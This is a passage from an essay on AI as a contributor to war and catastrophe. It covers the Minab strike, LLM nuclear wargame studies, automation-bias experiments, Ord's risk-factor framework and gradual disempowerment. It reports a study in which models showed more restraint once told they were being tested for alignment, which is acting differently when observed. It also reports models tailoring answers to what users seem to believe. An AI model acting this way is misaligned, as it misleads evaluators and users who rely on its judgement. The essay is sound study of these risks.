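Another weakness is that Maven cannot correct the authoritative database. If it flags a school and nobody changes the entry by hand, the warning could be accurate but in the wrong place, like the analyst's 2019 note.

Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", whoever made the decision. The military could do some of this checking in advance by inserting known schools and clinics into practice target lists, switching off Maven's warnings for some of them, and counting how many the reviewers still find. It could also complete its reviews of real strikes. The Jerusalem Post reported that, as of early July, the military had not ordered the full DIA assessment that almost always follows a strike this important, although one source said the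 assessment had to wait for the independent investigation.

### What Minab can show about a larger disaster

The scale of the Minab strike made it an atrocity, but it was not a global catastrophe and did not threaten humanity's future. It is still a clearer case of an official trusting bad information than the Chinese ship, because the harm occurred.

The answers to three of the four questions are that people made the final decision, the information was wrong, and no one has shown that the error served anyone's goal. The remaining question, whether the strike would have happened without AI, is still open. Shah and colleagues would class Maven's part as a mistake, because the analyst's note, like the unforwarded letter in the invented crisis, was apparently unavailable to it. Research on misaligned AI would not have helped. The usual measures against misuse would not have helped either, unless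 one regards the whole war as the harmful purpose, as Iran's government does.

The remedy under the accident account is to repair the database and link the tools, while under the structural account it is to change what commanders get credit for. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had conflated speed and scale with victory. Both remedies are sound, and the first is easier to carry out. People worried about loss of control can point to Feldstein's concern that reviewers have very little time to judge each target, though commanders could still have halted the campaign at any point.

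The risk-factor account is the most useful for thinking about larger disasters, because a system that speeds up every strike also multiplies any errors in the data. These errors are correlated, since one neglected database can put many wrong buildings on the same day's list. Nobody has published how many other entries were out of date.

A single wrong database entry could matter far more in a war between nuclear powers. China has missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. If an American database still listed a missile base as conventional after it had taken on a nuclear role, a strike on it could look to Beijing like the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. Every step that failed at Minab could fail there too, even with a person approving the target at the end. Minab provides no evidence about how a government would respond. China protested furiously but did not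 retaliate with force after the bombing of its embassy in Belgrade, though that strike did not hit a military base and China was not fighting in that war.

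## AI advice in simulated crises, and whether people follow it

An AI adviser can lead a government into war by mistake only if it gives bad advice and someone with authority acts on it. Researchers can't run experiments on a real nuclear crisis, so they have mostly studied these two steps separately. Some have put language models in charge of imaginary countries and recorded what the models did. Others have given people AI advice on small tasks and counted how often they took it. Neither kind of study alone can establish how likely a disaster is, because the simulations have no leader who might refuse the advice and the experiments have no war at stake.

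### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

The best-known simulation is in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), by a scholar of strategy at King's College London. It used three language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move and announced what it intended to do. Both sides then acted at the same time, and their actions could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender, through diplomacy and conventional war, to an all-out nuclear attack.

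At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games (95%). In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played against itself, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, such as alerts and posturing, in 40 turns. A model threatened a strategic nuclear attack, the kind that could destroy the other country, in 76% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had picked a lower option, and a rule that simulates accidents raised its move to all-out war.

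Threats seldom worked. The other side backed down after only 25% of nuclear moves. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something, even when losing. The mildest move any model made was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices.

News reports and King's College London have used the 95% figure for different things. The university's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives it as the share of games with nuclear threats. Payne's paper gives 95% as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, and also as the share with tactical nuclear use.

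GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. In games without one, it lost to every rival, and its most aggressive move was typically nuclear posturing. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won 75% of the games. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the scenarios themselves may explain part of the change. Even so, a defence ministry that had tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without deadlines would have thought it was a cautious adviser.

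### How much of this is the game

The rules explain some of the aggression. Once both moves are revealed, the side with the more aggressive move gains territory in proportion to the difference, and a big enough lead wins the game. Nuclear fighting wears down both sides' forces, but the number of dead is not part of the victory conditions. In some scenarios, the model was also told that its opportunity might not come again. Escalating was not clearly bad play under these rules. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in a larger share of its games than the other two models, and it also won the most. A prime minister asking for advice would care about things the scoring leaves out, and might mention them in the question.

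Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to treating simulations played only by language models as wargames. Both study nuclear escalation with wargames, which they regard as a way to find out how people think under pressure, whereas these simulations provide data about language models. They are not surprised that the models escalate, because published writing on nuclear strategy dwells on threats and resolve and says much less about how to back down or accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, while officials voice their doubts only in closed meetings, so those doubts never enter the training data. This explanation is plausible, though Panda and Reddie have not tested it and do not claim to have.

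Payne himself writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all his findings. He is interested in how the models reason, which he thinks will matter as they take on tasks such as assessing escalation.

### Older models, newer models and human experts

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) found that language models escalate. The study tested five models, each running all eight countries in a 14-turn simulation. Each country could choose from 27 actions, including disarmament. In a scenario that began without any conflict, nuclear strikes made up about 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none. They made up about 7% of the actions of GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the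 usual training to be safe and follow instructions, and its stated reason for one strike was "We have it! Let's use it."

GPT-3.5's 0.2% rate can't be compared directly with Payne's 95%, because it is a share of actions rather than of games. GPT-3.5 took nearly 600 actions in a typical simulation, so 0.2% works out to slightly more than one nuclear strike per simulation.

Unlike the previous two studies, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people playing the same game. It had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play advisers to the US president in a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated similar teams. The options included sanctions, cyber attacks and an invasion. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more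 capable models resembled the experts less.

The models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to let a new AI weapon pick targets, which could also escalate the crisis.

Other results are more worrying if a model is used as an adviser. Lamparth and colleagues told the models to simulate teams of pacifists or of "aggressive sociopaths", and this made no significant difference to what the teams recommended. When the models wrote out a team's discussion, the members hardly argued. GPT-3.5 also fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalating the crisis. The president had put protecting American lives and ships first, so the model may have been acting on that priority.

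These models are now old. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 newer ones, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, a simpler question. Each model played a leader deciding whether to start a full-scale war and rated its willingness from 0 to 100. The average was about 21. Chupilkin added one sentence to the top of the prompt, "You are tested for alignment with human values", and the average fell to about 7. All 20 models became less willing, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating fell from 27 to almost zero.

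The sentence also changed which factor had the most influence on the answers, from the chance of winning for 17 of the 20 models without it to civilian deaths for 12 of them with it. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to winning and to support at home. The weight they gave to civilians did not clearly increase overall. A ministry that tests an adviser in a way that looks like a test may therefore see more restraint than it will get in use. Chupilkin does not conclude that the models were deceiving anyone, and warns against reading the low scores as evidence that they are safe for military use, since the question was so stylized.

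The same kind of AI system can look reckless in a game that rewards escalation, reluctant when someone asks it directly about starting a war, and even more reluctant when told it is being tested. Simulations are therefore useful for finding out which conditions produce aggressive answers. They can't be used to estimate how likely an AI adviser would be to recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis, because that depends on what the staff ask it and what they tell it.

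These simulations also test only one kind of bad advice, which is a bad decision about what to do with facts the researchers supplied. In the cases of the Chinese ship and the school in Minab, people decided what to do based on wrong facts. A model that never escalated in Payne's game could still misread a cargo manifest.

### Whether people take the advice

Automation bias can lead someone to act on a wrong recommendation, or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Some Central Command staff reportedly made the second kind of error when they expected Maven to flag old intelligence. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when there is good reason to rely on it.

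Trusting automated systems too much and trusting them too little have both killed people. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people, after their automated systems misidentified the aircraft and the crews accepted the error. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. If a navy responded to the Patriot accidents by teaching its crews to distrust the computer, it could have more cases like the Vincennes.

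*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the largest experiment on whether people follow AI advice in a military setting. The researchers showed pictures of aircraft to about 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and asked whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten aircraft with some features hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

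People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer on the AI's advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a middling amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The differences are modest, and the estimate for the most knowledgeable people rests on a small group, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. People who had done well in the practice rounds were also less likely to switch.

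Changing an answer after receiving AI advice is not necessarily automation bias, because the advice may be right. The researchers decided at random whether it was, so it was presumably right about half the time, no better than chance, but participants had no way of knowing this. The experiment therefore gives better evidence of who tends to follow a machine's advice than of whether they should.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, when the AI was wrong, the cadets changed their answer to match it about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%, after adjustment for age, sex and some other differences. The cadets also took more notice of how well tested the adviser was. These results suggest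 that officers are less credulous than many critics of military AI assume. Kahn and colleagues think the academy's training may be the reason, but they did not test this, and the civilians had taken the survey three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI.

The cadets were no better at accepting good advice. In both groups, people kept their own answer after correct AI advice in about 45% of all trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues count these cases as algorithm aversion, but note that some people may have been confident in their first answer. The figure may also overstate how often people rejected good advice. The analysis is meant to cover only advice that contradicted the person's first answer, but it includes about as many trials as one would expect from all the easier rounds with AI advice. If so, some of the people counted as rejecting correct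 advice had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

In a recent experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time, and participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials. Most of those overrides were mistakes, since participants rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. They therefore rejected about 28% of the correct advice and accepted about 61% of the wrong advice. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted all the advice, but with their overrides they could have been right at most 64% of the time.

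The same experiment varied how the AI presented its advice, including whether it explained the advice in words. These changes affected how often people followed the advice, but not how well they told good advice from bad. This suggests that a better display or a warning label may not fix automation bias.

A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more errors of this kind with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. The same may happen with chatbots like the one that misidentified the ship's cargo.

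These studies differ from real government decisions. The adviser in the aircraft task gives a one-word verdict, whereas a chatbot can give pages of reasons and answer objections. The participants had seconds to decide and nothing at stake. A head of government would have more time, more people to consult and far more reason to be careful, but nobody has tested whether that would be enough to keep them from following bad AI advice.

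People may also follow a machine because their superiors tell them to. Kahn and colleagues point out that a military's procedures can require more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy justifies, in which case the fault lies with whoever wrote the procedures. They interpret Israel's use of the Lavender system in Gaza this way. They think the early reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the strikes reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

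### Multiplying the two chances

As an invented example, suppose governments go through 10,000 crises with an AI adviser. It gives a false warning of an attack in 200 of them, or 2%, and leaders go to war over one in ten of those warnings. That would mean 20 wars by mistake, or one for every 500 crises.

This sum is correct as long as one in ten is the rate for the warnings in question, but improving the system can change that rate. Suppose 180 of the 200 false warnings are clumsy. They mention a missile base that doesn't exist, for instance, and leaders act on only four of them. The other 20 are convincing, and leaders act on 16. Engineers then build a version that never makes the clumsy errors.

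| System | False warnings | Leaders act on | Share acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 200 (180 clumsy, 20 convincing) | 20 (4 clumsy, 16 convincing) | 10% |
| New | 20 (all convincing) | 16 | 80% |

The new system gives 90% fewer false warnings, but the number of wars by mistake falls by only 20%, to 16. At the old rate of one war per ten false warnings, there would be only two. The figure of 16 assumes that leaders treat a convincing warning as they did before. If they trust the new system more because it is so rarely wrong, there could be more than 16.

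The chance that the AI is wrong and the chance that people follow it can be linked in other ways. A crisis may produce unfamiliar data, on which the AI makes more errors, when people have the least time to check its answers. Language models also tend to adjust their answers to what the user seems to believe. A leader whose questions show that she fears an attack may therefore get false confirmation when she is most likely to accept it.

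But the need for a person to act on the advice can also reduce the danger. A recommendation to use nuclear weapons would alarm almost anyone, so the moves that made headlines in Payne's study may be the bad advice people are least likely to follow. A false report that the enemy is fuelling its missiles is easier to believe, because it looks like ordinary intelligence and leaves the decision to the reader.

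### The case that leaders will not hand over the decision

Some people think the scenario is far-fetched. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no political leader would hand the most important decision of their life to a machine, or follow its advice against their own judgement. Leaders are confident in themselves, and a democratic leader who proposed this would soon be out of office. Authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share power. In China, the authority to launch nuclear weapons belongs to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the head of the Communist Party.

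Militaries do not seem to want AI for this purpose either. They buy it for problems that require a lot of searching in little time, such as finding one mobile launcher among thousands of vehicles, but nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners chose long ago. The article cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces, none of which was for nuclear decisions. It also argues that enemies can fool AI too easily and that there are no data from past nuclear wars to train it on.

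This is a strong case against the idea that a government will connect a language model to its missiles, but a weaker one against the idea that leaders will act on AI advice. A leader who trusts only her own judgement still relies on other people to describe the situation, because she cannot check the satellite images of every launcher herself. In the false alarms of 1979 and 1983, the computers had no authority to launch anything, and the danger was that someone would believe the false warnings. AI can affect the information a president receives, through software that interprets sensor data or a summary that an analyst writes with a chatbot, even if the president never consults an AI. The officers who planned to board the Chinese ship apparently did not know that they were relying on AI.

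The procurement evidence has the same limitation. A military that bought software to recognize missile launchers in satellite images would not describe it as a system for nuclear decisions, even though its output could become the main reason for such a decision. Published requests would not reveal secret programmes either.

The AI Frontiers article accepts much of this. It warns that civilian language models inside military systems make things up, and that fake images have already misled the heads of nuclear-armed states. It concludes that AI is making humans more likely to start a nuclear war. The remaining disagreement is partly over words, since the article would count a war that began with a false AI report as one started by humans. The substantive question is how many independent checks there are between the AI's output and the leader, and whether the people making those checks also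 use AI, but governments keep most of that information secret.

### What a human in the loop can prevent

The most popular remedy is to keep a human in the loop. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 to do this for nuclear launches, and the US defence authorization act for 2025 calls for it in nuclear decisions.

Donald Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that, according to the Chinese account, AI should stay "always under human control". Voice of America reported that month that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this.

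Promises not to build a system that can launch nuclear weapons by itself are worth having. With such a system, a single false warning could start a war without giving someone like Stanislav Petrov a chance to doubt it. Governments give up little by making this promise, and it may reassure a rival that fears a launch within minutes. It is also the natural remedy for people who worry mainly about loss of control.

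But the promises would not change any figure in the table above, because a person already made the decision in every one of those crises. The strike on Minab showed that human approval helps only if something makes the person doubt what they are told. If the leader knows about the launchers only from the AI's report, her approval gives the report her authority but adds no information.

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues thought that AI was more likely to be limited to advising, and that this seemed safer, but they warned that people might come to carry out its proposals with minimal deliberation, which would leave the AI in charge in practice. This resembles the "passive" loss of control described in the International AI Safety Report. A treaty could forbid an AI from giving the order, but it is hard to see how it could prevent an AI from persuading a president to give it.

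People who see the danger as an accident would add training and testing. Training seems to have some value if the West Point results hold up. Testing should include crises with a deadline and questions that do not look like a test. But telling officers to be more sceptical may only make them reject more advice, both good and bad. Missing a warning of a real attack could also be a catastrophe, and governments will not accept a safeguard that makes missed warnings much more likely.

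A structural remedy would be to give leaders more time to decide. A deadline seems to make some models more aggressive, and it leaves people less time to check the advice. One way to give leaders more time is to keep missiles where a surprise attack cannot destroy them all, so that leaders can wait to verify a warning without losing the ability to retaliate.

An independent check, like the one that exposed the false alarm of 1979, is probably the best protection against misplaced trust in AI. Governments could require one for intelligence too, with a second source confirming any AI-assisted report of an imminent attack before anyone acts on it. In the invented crisis, a phone call to the foreign ministry would have been enough. The second source has to be separate, because if satellite and radar analysts both use the same model to interpret their data, one error could produce two reports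 that agree.

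## AI as a risk factor for war and other disasters

A false warning is dangerous mainly because governments already have missiles they could launch in response. Nuclear war was possible decades before chatbots existed, so bad AI advice would add to an existing danger. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to measure such additions in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's future.

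### Ord's measure of a risk factor

Ord distinguishes existential risks, which could themselves destroy humanity or its long-term potential, from risk factors, which make such a disaster more likely. An asteroid is an existential risk. His main example of a risk factor is a war between great powers. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he guesses that ruling out any such war for a century would reduce total existential risk by about a tenth. Since he puts the total at one in six, the threat of great-power war accounts for about 1.7 percentage points of it, and asteroids for far less than one. A diplomat who calms relations between Washington and Beijing might therefore do more for humanity's survival than an astronomer who tracks asteroids.

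The button can be written as a formula. Let X be an existential catastrophe within some period, and f the level of the risk factor. The risk that the factor now adds is

Pr(X | f = now) − Pr(X | f = minimum)

where Pr(X | f = now) means the probability of X if the factor stays at its present level. The risk that the factor could still add is

Pr(X | f = maximum) − Pr(X | f = now)

The risk that AI advisers could add in the future may matter more than the risk they add now. Governments have only recently begun to use them widely, so the current risk could be close to zero while the potential risk is large. The current level of risk can also change quickly. In 2020 Ord thought it almost unthinkable that great powers would fight each other that decade, but has since written that Russia's invasion of Ukraine made the danger substantially greater.

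The minimum is harder to define for AI advice than for great-power war, where it is no war. For AI advice, the minimum could be a world where no government uses AI, or one where every government uses it and checks the results. These give different answers, because without AI, human analysts would do the work and might make more serious errors. If they did, AI would be what Ord calls a security factor, something that lowers the risk.

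### Counting the same war twice

Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 0.2% a year without AI advisers and 0.3% with them. Both numbers are invented. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one war is about 5.8% without the advisers (1 − 0.998³⁰) and 8.6% with them (1 − 0.997³⁰). The advisers add 2.8 percentage points, which a forecaster could record in several ways.

| Where the extra 2.8 points go | "Nuclear" | "AI" | Total |
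|---|---|---|---|
| Under "nuclear" | 8.6% | 0% | 8.6% |
| Under "AI" | 5.8% | 2.8% | 8.6% |
| Under both | 8.6% | 2.8% | 11.4% |

The last row is wrong because it counts some wars twice. This can easily happen if nuclear specialists and AI specialists each include wars that start with a false AI report, and someone then adds up their estimates. The other two rows are both correct, and the choice between them may depend only on the wording of the question. But a government that saw only the top row might conclude that AI has nothing to do with nuclear war.

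Risk factors can also overlap. Suppose the extra wars happen only when a government has both a faulty AI adviser and just a few minutes to decide. Fixing the adviser would remove all 2.8 points, and so would giving the government more time. By Ord's measure, each factor contributes 2.8 points, although only 2.8 points can be removed in total. Ord accepts this and says the contributions of risk factors don't have to add up to the whole. Each figure is an estimate of the gain from removing one factor and leaving the rest alone.

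*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) deals with a related problem, double counting, by separating a sudden catastrophe involving AI from a gradual, permanent loss of human power. It gives a future with the gradual loss but no sudden catastrophe its own branch.

A nuclear war is also not necessarily an existential catastrophe. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates that nuclear war has about a one in 1,000 chance of causing one in the next century. If AI advice raised that by half, it would add one in 2,000, far less than the one in 60 he attributes to great-power war. That figure is larger because he expects rivalry between great powers to make every other danger worse, by ending cooperation and encouraging states to build new weapons. So if AI advice greatly affects humanity's chances of survival, it probably does so by making great powers more likely to fight, and not only by risking a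 mistaken launch.

### How existing AI could make older dangers worse

Most early writing on existential risk from AI assumed a system at least as capable as a person. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argued that much weaker systems could already be making other catastrophes more likely, and included a diagram showing how.

AI acts as a risk factor most importantly through rivalry between states. If each side fears that the other is getting ahead in AI, they may start an arms race, which makes a nuclear first strike more likely and gives developers a reason to skip safety work. The race also takes money and attention away from dealing with other dangers. This kind of risk is close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structural risk.

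AI can also make disasters more likely through social media, where algorithms choose posts that hold people's attention, and these are often false or divisive. A public that can't agree on the facts is harder to vaccinate in a pandemic, and its politicians find it harder to pass laws on climate change. Large technology companies can also lobby against regulation. AI surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power, and if such a regime became worldwide and permanent, that would be an existential catastrophe in itself.

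In Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram, rivalry between states affects five of the six sources of existential risk, while surveillance affects only one. They tentatively conclude that rivalry deserves more research, but call such comparisons speculative because the diagram's arrows don't show how large each effect is. The arrow for carbon emissions, for example, would look the same whether AI emitted a little or a lot. They cite an estimate that training a single language model released 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly one part in 100 million of the more than 35 billion tonnes the world emits each year. AI uses far more energy now than when that estimate was made.

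The diagram also leaves out most of AI's benefits, as acknowledged in the paper, so we can't use it to judge whether AI increases risk on balance. It barely covers AI advisers because the paper appeared before ChatGPT. In the diagram, AI makes nuclear war more likely mainly by worsening relations between states, but a false report about a missile base could lead to war even between states whose relations had been improving.

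Maas, Matteucci and Cooke examine the military side in more detail in a book chapter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least a million people, across several regions, within a few years. They doubt that swarms of autonomous weapons will cause one soon, because they are still too expensive and too hard to produce in large numbers to compete with existing weapons of mass destruction. They are more worried about AI in and around nuclear forces, and describe six ways it could make escalation more likely. If they are right, AI is likely to kill the most people by changing how governments use weapons they already have.

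### Collapse after many small failures

In the cases so far, someone gave or nearly gave a fatal order, such as to board the ship, strike the school or launch the missiles. AI might also contribute to a catastrophe that nobody could trace to one decision.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" catastrophes. A decisive catastrophe is sudden, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative one, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

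Her example takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Deepfakes have made it hard to know what is true, governments watch their citizens constantly, and hackers can break into homes through internet-connected refrigerators. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail, and governments can't organize a joint response because they are busy with their own crises and few people trust them. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

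On Kasirzadeh's account, the same cyberattack on a healthier society would have caused only brief disruption. Most of the risk built up over the years as companies and governments adopted AI faster than they could manage it, often for good reasons. An investigator who looked only at the last step would classify this as misuse, because somebody launched the cyberattack.

Ord is sceptical of scenarios that need several disasters at once. If two disasters each have a one in 100 chance and are unrelated, the chance of both is one in 10,000. He says such arguments need the disasters to be correlated, and under Kasirzadeh's hypothesis they are. If the same AI systems have weakened the power grid, the banks and public trust, the failure of one makes the others more likely to fail. Suppose a blackout has a one in 100 chance and would cause a financial collapse one time in five. The chance of both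 is then one in 500, 20 times the chance for unrelated disasters.

The weakest part of the scenario is the claim that nobody could recover. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected. She points to COVID-19, which spread worldwide from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble can spread quickly, but the world recovered from it. Europe also recovered from the Black Death, which killed between a quarter and a half of its population by the estimate Ord gives 80,000 Hours. The scenario doesn't explain what would prevent survivors from rebuilding.

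### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any collapse. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments and economies serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy. They think a less obvious reason matters more: institutions can't function without people. Companies need workers and customers, and in the United States about 60% of national income goes to labour. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator has to keep enough of them cooperative.

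AI could end companies' and states' dependence on people. A company that lets AI make its decisions may be faster and cheaper than one that insists on human approval, so cautious companies lose business or copy their rivals. As AI takes over the work, people lose their wages and their power to strike. A state that gets its revenue from taxing AI companies has less reason to do what its citizens want. Those companies can also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for people to reverse the change by voting.

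In the milder outcome, people remain rich but no longer decide much. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities, even as the economy grows. Kulveit and colleagues compare these people to cattle on an industrial farm, which depend on systems they neither understand nor influence.

People can lose control to AI without trusting it too much. For example, a finance ministry might ask an AI adviser to draft the budget. The draft is better than the one its staff wrote, so the minister uses it, and does the same every year. After 15 years, nobody in the ministry can write a budget or tell whether the AI's budget is a good one. The minister was right to take the advice each time, so this wasn't automation bias, but the ministry is no longer able to refuse the advice. The International AI Safety Report calls this kind of loss of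 control "passive".

A permanent loss of this kind would be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definitions, and not just a risk factor. But delegation would be a risk factor long before it became permanent. If an intelligence agency's analysts forget how to read satellite images without AI, they will find it harder to notice when the AI has misread them.

### Objections to the gradual accounts

Almost any technology could qualify as a risk factor. Railways may have helped cause the First World War, and the printing press probably contributed to Europe's religious wars. Ord also worries about how broad the category is. He tells 80,000 Hours that better education probably lowers existential risk, so people who already wanted to work on education could claim to be protecting humanity's future, and neglected dangers would get less attention.

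One answer is that his measure gives the size of each factor, so people can ignore the small ones. This answer is less convincing because the sizes are mostly guesses. Kulveit and colleagues give another answer, specific to AI. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to decide which sum to do. AI could take over that judgement too, which might leave no further kind of work for people to move into.

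Critics can also say that the gradual accounts are too vague to test. Kasirzadeh discusses the objection that small disruptions interact in ways too complex to predict. She replies that this complexity is a reason to monitor them, so regulators can detect early signs of instability. Monitoring is sensible policy, but her reply leaves open what evidence would show that the hypothesis is wrong, and she leaves locating the critical thresholds to later work. It would help to choose measures in advance, such as how long cities take to restore power after a large blackout. If those times kept falling for ten years while the use of AI grew, that would count against her hypothesis.

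Kulveit and colleagues' account looks easier to test, because labour's share of American income has been stable for over a century and a lasting fall would be visible. But they present a simple model in which wages rise at first as AI spreads, then collapse before AI has automated everything. Rising wages early on would therefore be consistent with their account being either right or wrong.

Another criticism, from Jedlička (2026) in *Why do we need social singularity?*, is that both accounts treat people as bystanders. They describe many ways in which one problem makes another worse, but hardly any in which people notice the problem and fight back. For example, English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. Jedlička also thinks a single worldwide slide into powerlessness is unlikely because countries govern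 AI differently. The European Union regulates it more strictly than the United States does, and China's government keeps tight control over it.

This criticism is partly unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose sketch of an accumulative catastrophe includes temporary recoveries. It applies more strongly to Kulveit and colleagues, though they do ask why people wouldn't coordinate to stop the process. They reply that economic pressure would also influence the state and the culture that people would rely on to resist it. History gives some support to both sides. The machine-breakers lost, but workers later won shorter hours and the vote, when factories still needed their labor. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this advantage would disappear.

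Resistance might not make the world safer either. Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives. A government facing unrest at home and a rival abroad would find it harder to examine a warning calmly.

### Hotlines, spare capacity and limits on delegation

If AI is a risk factor, familiar disasters should happen more often and take longer to recover from. A war that AI made more likely might look much like any other war. Even a large increase in the risk of war would be hard to detect, since in the invented example AI advisers shorten the average gap between nuclear wars from 500 years to about 333. Researchers would have to study near misses instead, such as the planned boarding of the Chinese ship, and militaries rarely disclose them.

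The recommendations also differ from those of people who work on AI safety. In the same example, even perfectly harmless AI advisers would only lower the 30-year risk of nuclear war from 8.6% to 5.8%. Better communication between rivals could help prevent wars from any cause. If it cut the yearly risk from 0.3% to 0.15%, the 30-year risk would fall to 4.4%, but nobody knows whether it could achieve that much.

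A hotline between rival states doesn't work if one side refuses to answer, as China's defence minister did in February 2023 when his American counterpart called after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Maas and colleagues note that most states developing military AI have not worked with their adversaries on confidence-building measures, which are agreements meant to reduce mutual suspicion. Such agreements could include a promise to answer each other's calls.

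For slower dangers, the aim is to build institutions that can keep working through a shock. Hospitals can keep procedures that work without a network, and electricity companies can keep staff who know how to restart a grid by hand. Kasirzadeh recommends central, international control for superintelligent AI, but many separate bodies for accumulative risks. Each body would watch one sector and share what it finds, much as financial regulators watch for trouble spreading between banks. Similarly, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), much of the work on gradual loss of control will probably come after developers have built the AI, and will involve managing how society adopts it and making sure that people can still meet their basic needs.

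Limits on delegation are the recommendation most likely to conflict with work on safer AI. A more reliable adviser gives fewer false warnings, but it also gives a ministry more reason to let its own experts go. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend is not enough. A truly helpful adviser might warn a minister that her staff were losing their skills, and she might listen. But if a competing ministry or company ignored the same warning and saved money, she would be under pressure to ignore it too.

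A ministry could require its staff to prepare one assessment in ten without AI and compare the results. This would maintain their skills and catch some of the AI's errors, though it would take some extra time. A rival that skipped the exercise would be slightly faster, so the rule would last longer if both sides adopted it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest some ways to slow the process, but write that no one has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping it.

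## Deliberate misuse: biological attack and seizure of power

Deliberate misuse is the easiest kind of AI risk to recognize. A terrorist might plan a biological attack with a chatbot's help, or a leader might use AI to seize power. AI companies already have measures against biological misuse, but these would do almost nothing about a well-meaning official who trusts bad advice.

### How much AI helps a novice in the laboratory

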